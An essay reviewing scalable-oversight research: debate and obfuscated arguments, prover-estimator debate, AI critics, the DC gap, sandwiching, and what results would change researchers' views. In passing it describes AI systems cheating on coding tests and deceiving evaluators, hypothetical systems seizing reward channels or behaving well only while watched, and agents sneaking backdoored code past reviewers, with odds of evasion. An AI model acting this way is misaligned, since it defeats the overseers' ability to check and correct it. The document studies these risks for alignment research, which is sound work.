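A careful reviewer with an honest critic can still get stuck. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges, many on physics questions. At first, dishonest debaters won with familiar tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement early and picking its meaning later. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. But they found one strategy they could not counter.

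In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has many steps, only a few of them contain errors, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. To build such an argument, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then does the same for the subclaim. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

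If judges ignored every long argument of this kind, they would also ignore many honest arguments, which often look the same. Two of the honest physics arguments had around 30 steps even with less than half of their structure filled in. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 necessary steps, and errors are independent, the conclusion has only about a 74% chance of holding. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

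The skeptics' clearest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast primality test, which shows that such factors exist without finding them, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to know which, the honest debater would have to get closer to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

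If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again and repeats the claim for each half. The smaller factor lies below about $2^{1{,}024}$, so it takes roughly 1,024 halvings to reach a single number, and random guessing reaches the factor with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}024}$. In practice the debate always ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge sides with the dishonest debater. The same halving game exposed Alice's false count of primes in Irving and colleagues' example, but there Bob, the honest debater, knew which half was false.

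Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring. They worried more about the physics arguments, where they found no similar clue for the judge. They concluded that debate might let people verify arguments too large to check unaided, but the arguments might still have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

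Leike said in 2023 that he didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He had never seen good reason to believe that debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big blocker for alignment research for a while. Christiano partly agreed. He considered them a big part of why debate was unlikely to scale indefinitely without conceptual progress, but saw little indication that they were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems. These views amount to a prediction that the method will work at first and later stop working, though neither man said at what level of ability that would happen.

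### What prover-estimator debate repairs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability. Alice then says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim to examine next. She earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's numbers.

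Suppose Alice makes an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither player can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He can therefore consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and if she obfuscates again, the error shrinks to about one point. So she has no way to gain much, even though Bob never found the flaw.

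Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy in which Alice often lies, there is a Bob who holds her to a low expected reward using somewhat more computation than she does. But their guarantee that an honest Alice does well requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly herself and that her argument is stable. They call a step $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

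Their example of a stable step is a majority vote among studies of a drug. If two-thirds of the studies find that it works, an error has to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, so $\rho=4$ however many studies there are. A step that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho=10$, since an error in any one of them ruins it. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows like $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds, compared with $q^d$ for guessing at random among $q$ subclaims. With ten subclaims, three rounds and $\rho=4$, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000. If every subclaim is necessary, $\rho=q$ and the protocol needs as many debates as random guessing.

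The bound on Bob's extra computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theory needs steps with few subclaims. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will find him. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

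The repair therefore keeps out bad arguments but also shuts out some good ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) write in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that their result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They can prove that such arguments exist when the truth has enough independent evidence behind it, but people would have to judge whether the evidence is independent. In the comments there, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem, because the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring both. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

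In the same discussion, Irving stressed that Bob must know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model, he expected her to find arguments that she can handle but Bob cannot defend against. This condition is a problem when older models are used to oversee newer ones. Human error is a separate problem. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list good human input among the things debate needs in addition to a solution for obfuscated arguments.

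### Knowledge that a model cannot explain

Debate checks reasoning, but models also know things by generalizing over data, which Barnes and Christiano distinguish from knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning. Human experts also know many things this way, and they are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Even step-by-step reasoning can be hard to check, because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, a computation can be short in the AI's own terms but infeasibly long in a form that people can judge.

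Suppose a company trains a model on measurements of millions of molecules and uses it to design drugs. The model proposes a molecule that lowers blood pressure very well, but its network also detects a resemblance to molecules that harmed the liver. The resemblance is spread over thousands of weak correlations, and no known mechanism explains it. A critic built from the same model might output the critique "this will probably damage the liver", but it has no evidence that the reviewer can check.

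If the reviewer ignores warnings like this, training rewards the designer for a harmful drug, but if she accepts them, it rewards the critic for unsupported alarms, whether true or false. She could find out by running a trial, but that means giving someone the drug. Leike's rule of discarding work that rests on a hunch would also discard the model's good drugs, since its grounds for thinking them safe are equally hard to state. A small DC gap wouldn't help much here, because researchers measure it with planted flaws that people already know how to describe.

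Christiano described a related dilemma in 2023. If overseers judge proposed actions before they are carried out, AI systems will come to know things about the consequences that the overseers don't, and the overseers lose the benefit of that knowledge. If they judge by results instead, they get the benefit, but a system could earn the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors or the reward channel. He thought neither problem was huge yet, but that the gap between the two approaches could grow quickly.

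On this view, in fields where outcomes are available, models trained on assisted human judgment should fall further and further behind models trained directly on outcomes. Barnes thinks even a much better debate protocol would leave some of this knowledge out of reach, because models may know things that they can't support with any argument humans can understand. She mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without any paired translations. It might translate correctly without being able to show anyone that its translations are correct.

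### The client who doesn't know what to ask

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) focuses on the people using the AI rather than on the AI itself. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to be like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

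In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. The model produces the sort of text that usually follows such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with the outcome. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

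Developers normally fix failures after seeing them, which doesn't work if nobody can see the failure. Better critics may not help either if the client decides what they look for. Wentworth's remedy is for people to learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial understanding would help. This partly resembles Leike's view, since his confidence in 2026 also rested on the researchers knowing their own field.

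A later reviewer of the essay objected that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so an ignorant client can still benefit from an expert. The reviewer thought developers might benefit somewhat from outsourcing if they moved slowly and kept strong guardrails, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless company could ask its own AI about alignment and get reckless advice.

### Systems that are dangerous before they are useful

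Yudkowsky's objection would stand even if reviewers never made a mistake, because a system that is already trying to kill people has every reason to write excellent research and honest critiques while people are watching. Christiano, who doesn't find the view compelling, traces it partly to a belief that AI systems will begin to improve themselves explosively before they become highly competent at other research. He expects self-improvement to become critical at about the time when AI systems are better than humans at contributing to AI progress, and gives roughly even odds that alignment comes first.

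Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky's reasons have held up poorly. He cites an old comment by Yudkowsky about asking an AI what effects a plan would have. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that getting an AI to understand human language is very hard, and that talking might itself require reasoning about how to bring about consequences. Language models now understand the relevant parts of language without, as far as anyone can tell, wanting to kill anybody. Christiano still agrees that getting an AI to reveal what it is really thinking may be hard, and he sees a significant probability that everyone will die because people fail to solve that problem.

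Others who worry about this add that AI abilities might jump suddenly. A human-level assistant might invent techniques that work on a slightly smarter system, but the next system could be far smarter, and nobody would have had a chance to test the techniques at that level, where they matter. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, complained in 2023 that OpenAI's plan amounted to building human-level AI within four years and then telling it to solve alignment.

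That year, Yudkowsky asked Leike how he would tell whether he was failing. Leike answered that he would watch the data, including measurable progress on oversight and how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. But a model that behaves well because it can't yet do harm produces the same data as an aligned one. Claude's coding for Leike's team looks like help from a system that isn't trying to kill anyone. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can answer that he never meant that kind of help. That may be fair, but it makes his prediction very hard to test unless he says in advance what kind of help would count.

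### When each failure would show up

An experiment with AI critics bears on these positions very differently, depending on when each one expects the failure.

| Position | When it expects failure | What experiments with critics should show |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for approval (Wentworth) | From the start, on fuzzy tasks | Reviewers approve bad work more often as training pushes harder for approval, while crisp tasks go well |
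| Persuasive informal arguments (Dai) | From the start, where standards are unsettled | Reviewers are confident about flawed arguments, and critics sway them in both directions |
| Obfuscated arguments (Barnes and Christiano) | Past a threshold | Honest debaters win until the arguments become too long or fragile, then stop gaining |
| Knowledge without arguments (Barnes and Christiano) | Past a threshold | Critics report planted flaws, but assisted judgment falls behind training on outcomes |
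| The ignorant client (Wentworth) | Possibly from the start, but unseen | Good results, because the people who designed the test share the blind spot |
| Dangerous before useful (Yudkowsky) | At a threshold that the experiments cannot reveal | Good results until the system can act against its developers |

Success with current models on a fuzzy task, under heavy optimization, would be direct evidence against the first two positions. It would have little bearing on the next two, since a method's success so far doesn't show where its threshold lies. Researchers can, however, look for obfuscation early by building long arguments on purpose.

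The last two positions need a different kind of evidence. Leike's idea comes closest to providing it. He suggests deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight catches it. This test can show that oversight misses a deception the developers know about. But if the oversight catches it, a skeptic can still reply that the developers chose the deception, and that one nobody had thought of might get through.

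## Which results has each side said would change its view?

Either side can explain away results that count against its view of an oversight method, so it helps if people say beforehand what would change their minds. Leike has done this more than anyone else in the debate, though he has never given a number for any of his conditions. In the tables below, "stated" means that the person said the result would count against their view or change it. "Implied" means that the condition follows directly from an argument they made, and "inferred" means that deriving the condition requires an extra assumption they might reject.

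### Leike's conditions

| Result that would count against Leike's view | When | Status | Is there a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of research agree no more often than chance | 2022 | Stated | Yes, for conference papers |
| Alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce | 2022 | Stated | No direct one, because it needs an answer key |
| The DC gap is large on bigger models or harder tasks | 2022, 2023 | Stated | Yes, with planted flaws |
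| AI help doesn't make people better at spotting planted flaws | 2022, 2023 | Implied | Yes, by randomized trial |
| A capable agent gets a flawed artifact past a motivated supervisor who has an equally capable assistant | Undated online comment | Implied | In part |
| A model needs little coaching to lie consistently enough to pass oversight | 2023 | Implied | Feasible with harmless goals |
| Preventing the worst failures takes a lot of new philosophy | Undated online comment | Implied | No |

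In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike asked whether chance-level agreement among NeurIPS reviewers wouldn't be evidence against automating alignment research. The reviewers had already been found to agree more often than chance, so the result didn't count against his view. Repeating the test on alignment proposals would be more informative. Suppose two committees each accepted 25% of the same 200 AI-written proposals. They would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so agreement below roughly 69% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Leike hasn't said what level of agreement on such proposals would worry him.

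The condition he has repeated most is a large DC gap, which he told Filan would be "very worrying" because either the oversight is missing many flaws or the assistant isn't trying very hard to help. But his plan could still work despite a gap if people have another way to find the flaws, and it allows for a fairly large alignment tax. So a large gap would probably lower his opinion of critics, but it probably wouldn't make him give up the plan unless the other ways of finding flaws failed too.

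He accepts that evidence could also lower his confidence, and told Filan that if RLHF hadn't worked on language models, he would have had to believe that alignment was harder than he thought. His confidence rose from 60% to 85% in a year of good news, so bad news should have lowered it. If he had thought good and bad news equally likely, it should have fallen to 35% on bad news, since the two outcomes have to average 60%. He gave five reasons for his optimism, but the only bad result he specified was the failure of RLHF.

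His view has actually shifted in response to the behavior of released models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls getting nervous in early 2025, when models that developers had trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and deceiving evaluators. He wrote an internal memo about it at Anthropic and now says the memo aged badly. Automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving in a staged scenario and a third judges the transcript, reassured him. Claude models from September and November 2025 did much better than those from May. The later models might have behaved well because they suspected a test, but when Anthropic removed a dataset that encouraged such suspicion, the resulting model was less suspicious and better behaved.

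Leike implies that he would change his view if misbehavior grew as developers scaled up reinforcement learning and simple fixes stopped working. This is a real test, and he seems to have taken it seriously. But it involves models whose transcripts people can still read, so it provides little evidence about whether assisted evaluators can judge work that they could not judge alone. His team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks is more relevant to that question, and it left him more optimistic than ever. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning, so his team's techniques had nothing to add.

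The problem of obfuscated arguments didn't change his view either. He already accepts that RRM works badly on tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to do, so an example from number theory matters to him only if alignment research is also that hard to evaluate.

He concedes more about philosophy, where he is less optimistic about AI help than in technical research. Judging philosophy is often much harder than judging technical research, and may not always be easier than writing it. He can easily imagine a charismatic AI-written manifesto that is very persuasive and very hard to refute. But he doubts that avoiding the worst failures requires solving many new philosophical problems. He sees much of decision theory as part of making models more capable, and he would postpone questions about which beings matter morally. Dai, who thinks alignment resembles philosophy, would presumably disagree.

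### Offense against defense

The test most relevant to the dispute appears in a comment where Leike contrasted his approach with Christiano's. He wanted to know whether a smart agent could sneak a malicious artifact, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human supervisor who has help from a similarly smart AI system trained to assist. Unlike the DC gap, this test includes the human supervisor, and the flaw comes from an agent trying to hide it.

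To run this test, researchers could ask an agent to complete a programming task while planting a harmless backdoor. A reviewer, assisted by a critic built from the same model, would then accept or reject the program. The researchers would mix in programs without backdoors, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. They would report how often backdoored programs were accepted and how often sound ones were rejected, then repeat the test with the next generation of models as both attacker and critic.

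How good the defense must be depends on what happens after a failed attempt, which Leike didn't specify. If the reviewer catches 95% of backdoors, an agent that can try 20 times without consequences has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If developers shut the agent down after its first failure, its chance of success is 5%, or 0.25% if it needs two successes in a row. Someone who trusts developers to react could therefore find the same catch rate reassuring, while someone who doesn't could find it alarming.

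Parts of this test exist. Leike wrote in 2026 that researchers can measure progress on control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned) by having AI systems attack the safeguards. Code is the easiest place to start, but Wentworth already expects assisted evaluation to do better where the concepts are precise, so a test that bears on his view would ask the agent to write a research proposal with a hidden flaw.

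Leike suggested a related test of how hard it is to turn a model into a convincing liar. Testers would give the model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and count how many hints it needs before it can lie consistently without confessing when asked. If models needed almost no hints, that would suggest that current training already produces something close to the system he fears.

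### The crux that Wentworth accepted

In the 2022 discussion, Christiano took Wentworth to be claiming that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is "basically perfect". Christiano thought this obviously wrong. Wentworth replied that it sounded like a crux, a point on which the rest of the disagreement depends, and bookmarked it for later. This is the clearest case of a skeptic agreeing with an opponent about where they differ. Neither proposed an experiment, but the claim implies a prediction.

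Suppose a fraction $b$ of a model's proposals are good. An evaluator passes all the good ones and mistakenly passes a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. The share of approved proposals that are good is then

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)f}.$$

| Bad proposals the evaluator passes ($f$) | Good share of approved work if 30% of proposals are good | If 1% are good | If one in a million is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 2% | 0.0002% |
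| 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 91% | 0.1% |

If 30% of proposals are good, even a mediocre evaluator is useful and every improvement helps. But if one in a million is good, an evaluator who passes only one bad proposal in a thousand will still approve almost entirely bad work, which is the situation Wentworth describes. The disagreement therefore depends as much on how rare good work is in the model's output as on the evaluator. Wentworth's counting argument implies that good work is astronomically rare. Christiano's reply about human authors is in effect that writers don't pick documents at random, so the share of good proposals, $b$, could be much higher.

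Training complicates this, because a model that learns from an evaluator's approval produces more of whatever that evaluator approves. An experiment on the central disagreement would therefore train a separate copy of one model against each of several evaluators, such as a reviewer with ten minutes, the same reviewer with a critic, and the reviewer with a critic and a whole day. Specialists who have the correct answers would then grade the work that each evaluator approved. Without training against each evaluator, the experiment would miss the flaws that a model learns to get past that evaluator.

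If the share of good work rose steadily while evaluators were still making many mistakes, that would count against Wentworth, at least for that subject and that amount of training. If the share stayed near zero until evaluators were almost flawless, that would count against Christiano. A bad result for the ten-minute reviewer alone would not decide between them, because Christiano already grants that short evaluations are easy to fool. Wentworth might not accept this design, so it is an inference that the first result would change his view.

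Wentworth expects evaluation to be easy in fields with robust formal concepts, so success in mathematics wouldn't surprise him. He would be surprised if assisted evaluators did as well in fields without such concepts, or if somebody found a formal definition of a property like deception that a system couldn't satisfy while violating the definition's intent. The second result would answer his objection only for that property. Christiano expects people to be able to recognize such a definition when they see one, which would need a separate test.

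### Conditions from the others

Irving and his colleagues said that a judge whose view is still swinging at the end of a debate is a warning sign for the method. This is easy to check, but a judge could also settle firmly on the wrong answer.

Bowman is not known to have said what would change his view, but his sandwiching proposal implies that it would be bad news if non-experts with AI help kept falling short of experts. People disagree about how much a success would show. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant said that sandwiching had worked wonderfully. Another replied that when people and an AI together beat the AI alone, this shows only that people were still better at something, an advantage he said won't last. He was more impressed when non-experts with AI help beat non-experts without it, provided that nobody had trained the assistant on expert labels, a condition researchers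 can meet. But he suspected that even then the assistant might be imitating the human experts in its training text, which contains no superhuman experts to imitate.

That discussion followed an essay by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger thinks current models are quite well aligned but doesn't take much comfort from this, because people can still check their work directly. He has changed his mind on a related question. After models stayed predictors through substantial scaling, he lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone (training a model only to predict text) would create a coherent misaligned system, from 5–10% to 1–5%. The equivalent evidence for oversight would be an experiment in which evaluators succeed on work too complex for them to check directly.

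Hubinger also expects that using each model to oversee the next will get harder, because he thinks capabilities grow exponentially and so the gap between successive models widens. Another participant objected that whether the gap widens depends on the unit. If the length of task that models can complete goes from one hour to two and then four, the gap grows in hours but stays the same as a ratio. Researchers could avoid choosing a unit by measuring how often each model catches its successor's planted errors. A steady rate over several generations would weaken Hubinger's reason for worry, though he hasn't said so.

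In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith says he would be more optimistic about empirical alignment research if AI systems came to do research in fields such as biology and physics as well as the best human experts, because people evaluate research in those fields in much the same way. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as work on threat models or overall strategy, where people can only think and argue and never get to see the answer. He doubts that a large team of average crowd workers could judge new work in string theory, even if they divided the task and heard AIs debate it, and he fears that human experts might be in the same position with superhuman research. Researchers could run the crowd-worker experiment today. If such studies found that even the best oversight methods don't go very far, which Carlsmith allows is possible, he would rely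 more on studying how the AI systems themselves work and generalize.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that AI-generated research will contain systematic errors, concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, 0.8% get past all three, but if they share the same blind spots, 20% do. Leike has suggested having models replicate interesting results many times, which helps much less if the models share blind spots. Researchers could partly test the paper's prediction by planting errors and counting how often models miss the same ones. A low overlap would count against the paper's view.

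| Person | Result that would change or weaken the view | Status | Is there a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, 2022 | Evaluation becomes easier than generation well before the evaluator is nearly perfect | Stated: he accepted Christiano's wording | Feasible where specialists hold the answers |
| Wentworth, 2022 | People find robust formal concepts for the properties that matter | Implied | No, only a search |
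| Dai, 2022 | Reviewers' confidence in informal arguments matches how well the arguments survive later scrutiny | Inferred | Feasible, but slow |
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Judges reliably tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones | Implied | Feasible |
| Christiano, 2023 | Training on judgments of proposed actions keeps up with training on outcomes | Implied | Feasible where outcomes are safe to observe |
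| Irving, 2018 | Judges keep changing their minds until the end of a debate | Stated | Yes |
| Bowman, 2022 | Non-experts with AI help keep falling short of experts | Implied | Yes |
| Hubinger, 2025 | Evaluators succeed on work that they can't check directly | Implied | Only with stand-ins |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | AI systems match top human experts in other sciences | Stated | No experiment, but people can watch for it |
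| Yudkowsky | None known | | |

Yudkowsky pressed Leike to say what would change his mind, but he isn't known to have said what result from critique-based oversight would make him more hopeful. Leike has suggested one candidate, a demonstration that a fairly weak system can do useful alignment research, such as a theorem prover whose output a simple program can check. He thinks people will be able to show this. For him the remaining question is how much goal-directed planning it takes to do 95% or 99% of the work.

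### How precise the conditions are

Leike's conditions are more precise than the skeptics' because he names measurements that people know how to make. But he sets no thresholds, so after a disappointing result he could still call the gap small or the tax acceptable. He also gave a target date, telling Filan in 2023 that his team at OpenAI wanted to be mostly done with the automated alignment researcher in three years, by mid-2026, if models were capable enough by then. In January 2026 he described the automated researcher as "in sight". Because the target depended on model capability, it is hard to call it a failed prediction.

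Most of the skeptics' conditions for changing their view are implied, partly because of the kind of claim they make. Leike needs assisted evaluation to work on enough of the research, which a sample of tasks can test. Wentworth needs only one property that can't be verified, and no number of successes can rule that out. Even if he were shown to be wrong about the crux in a dozen subjects, he could still say that strategic deception is different. To make his view testable, he would have to name the property in advance and say what would count as verifying it.

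In 2022, Leike asked whether skeptics would change their view if an automated researcher wrote papers on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) that specialists considered real progress. Someone with Dai's worries could say no, since the worry is that specialists may be too easily convinced. Leike also suggested that language models might produce new insights into how neural networks work that then prove useful. That result would be harder to dismiss because the insights' usefulness doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

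Some conditions can't be tested in any feasible experiment. Researchers can count a flaw that every reviewer missed only if they planted it or it came to light later. They can't try oversight on a vastly superhuman system before one exists, and a test that left a dangerous system free to succeed would cause the harm it was meant to study. One commenter in the discussion of Hubinger's essay, who referred readers to Yudkowsky's writing, held that Claude 3 Opus had come no more than a millionth of the way to human-like values. He argued that what matters is what the model would want if its options expanded without limit. Neither good behavior by present models nor a good critic can show what that would be.

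## Do AI critiques help people find errors, and does the help last as models grow?

Researchers have tested two of Leike's conditions: whether AI help makes people better at spotting planted flaws, and whether models state the flaws they can detect. AI critics have usually helped people find more flaws, but the results for serious flaws are mixed. Recent studies also found that people with AI help adopt the AI's mistakes.

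### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked paid labelers to find flaws in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, such as a story's setting. For each aspect, the researchers used three summaries: one by the model, one by a person doing an honest job, and one in which the same person had planted a subtle flaw. One labeler reviewed each summary unaided, while another also saw eight critiques written by the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

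Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have accepted whatever the model offered. The summaries with planted flaws help check this, because the people who wrote them knew what the flaws were. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error. The researchers also judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

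Even with AI critiques, labelers missed the planted flaw more often than they found it. Critiques helped them find more flaws of all kinds, but the biggest increase was in minor flaws rather than major or critical ones. The task was also easy, as OpenAI noted that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

Leike thought the result was surprisingly strong because a model that was no better than people had still helped them with something they could already do. A skeptic can draw the opposite conclusion, because a labeler who reads the whole passage can settle whether a critique is right. The critics may therefore only have made up for a lack of attention, whereas critique-based oversight also has to make up for a lack of ability. Saunders and colleagues, who had trained the critics on the work of the same pool of labelers, similarly described the experiment as using models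 to make those labelers more careful.

### Do critics keep up with larger generators?

The same paper contains an early test of the proponents' prediction that critics will keep pace with generators. The researchers trained five models of different sizes to write summaries and to criticize their own. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. The share of summaries in which labelers found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. But among the summaries that labelers criticized, larger models were more likely to write a helpful critique of their own work, so the critics were improving faster than the generators.

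The trend held even when the researchers counted every summary, including those in which labelers had found nothing wrong. But labelers also decided which critiques were helpful, so the results don't include flaws that both the critic and the labelers missed, which are the flaws skeptics worry about most.

Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold if developers trained both the summarizer and the critic with reinforcement learning. On four artificial tasks with known right answers, such as adding six-digit numbers, the trend was similar but less clear. The best model's critiques were also much less helpful than those written by people.

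### Flaws that models detect but don't state

To measure the DC gap, the researchers compared a model's abilities as generator (G), discriminator (D) and critic (C) on one scale. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them by different methods.

For G, the researchers took an answer at random. For D, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain flaws. For C, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious flaw. They then compared the quality of the chosen answers. The DC gap is the amount by which D beats C.

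One measure of quality was how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same model. If the ordinary answer is one of the two original answers, a perfect chooser picks it half the time, which counts as a tie, and picks a better one the other half, for a win rate of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 75\%$. A random chooser gets 50%. If the discriminator's choices won 65% of the time and the critic's won 60%, for example, the gap would be five points.

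This method favors the critic slightly. A person checks each critique, so the critic can guess and get credit if it is right, whereas nobody checks the discriminator. Saunders and colleagues thought this could make the gap negative. The gap was negative for addition and for a set of reading-comprehension questions, but positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model had to find true or false values that satisfy a formula.

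On summaries, the gap between critics and discriminators stayed about the same as models grew, though both may have pulled slightly further ahead of generators. The researchers' partial explanation was that a discriminator can use clues that aren't flaws. For example, it might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that a summary has problems because that labeler's summaries often do. Training may also have mattered, since the critics learned by imitating human critiques and were therefore unlikely to write one that no labeler would have written.

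The two sides can therefore read the gap differently. If it comes mostly from the model guessing based on style, it could persist indefinitely without the evaluator missing anything. If it comes from real flaws that the model can't put into words, it is an early case of what Barnes and Christiano described, where a model has knowledge it can't give arguments for. The measurement can't distinguish these cases, and the paper acknowledges that such flaws may be a core difficulty of alignment. Leike's worry that the gap didn't shrink is most serious for work whose flaws people can't find on their own.

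*RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark for overstating how useful critiques were. That benchmark counted a critique as good whenever it reached the right verdict on an answer, even if the critic gave a bad reason. *RealCritic* instead scores a critique by whether it leads to a better solution.

*LEDGE* (2026) examines image generators that check and edit their own pictures, and calls the basic critic "a good gate but a weak diagnoser". The critic left 89% of correct images alone. It sent 53% of the failed images for editing, but correctly named the error and the object involved in only 39% of them. A critic trained on correct diagnoses was right about 79.9% of all images, compared with 51.0% for an untrained one. Some of that gain may come from the test's fixed templates, since a rule based only on the prompt could guess the exact error in about half of the failures.

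This supports proponents' hope that training can narrow the gap, at least where developers have correct answers to train on. But neither study repeats the 2022 measurement on successive generations of models, so it is unclear whether the DC gap itself has shrunk.

### People working with a chat assistant

Labelers in the summary experiment could have done the work without help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) instead looked for tasks that people did badly alone, following a sandwiching design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. One task was multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. The other was a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to answer. The assistant was a chat model with no special training as a critic.

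Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it. They learned the right answer after each question. On both tasks, people with the assistant did better than both the unaided participants and the model alone.

| Task | People alone | Best result by the model alone | People with the assistant | Majority vote of people with the assistant | Experts or careful readers |
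|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% | 78% | 90% |
| Timed story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% | 86% | 94% |

These averages cover only four people per task. The researchers dropped one participant from each group for scoring too high alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), since a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack the relevant skill. They acknowledged that these exclusions made it harder to observe cases where the assistant didn't help.

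The assistant raised confidence as well as accuracy. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the 100 questions, the group's combined vote reached the scale's maximum confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model stated them confidently and they had no way to check. Dai expects something similar from persuasive informal arguments.

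Bowman and colleagues saw the experiment as encouraging evidence that researchers could study oversight with existing models, but they did not think chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones. A skeptic can point out that the advantage came from participants learning to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, where they could still contribute. That contribution shrinks as models get better at reasoning. Some of the participants' tactics could still help even when models reason well, however. They asked for quotes they could look up in the story, and they asked about small facts before asking for an answer. One participant said that asking in this order kept false answers from influencing them.

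### Invented bugs and false alarms

OpenAI's next experiment studied critiques of code instead of summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), including Leike, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to criticize code written by ChatGPT.

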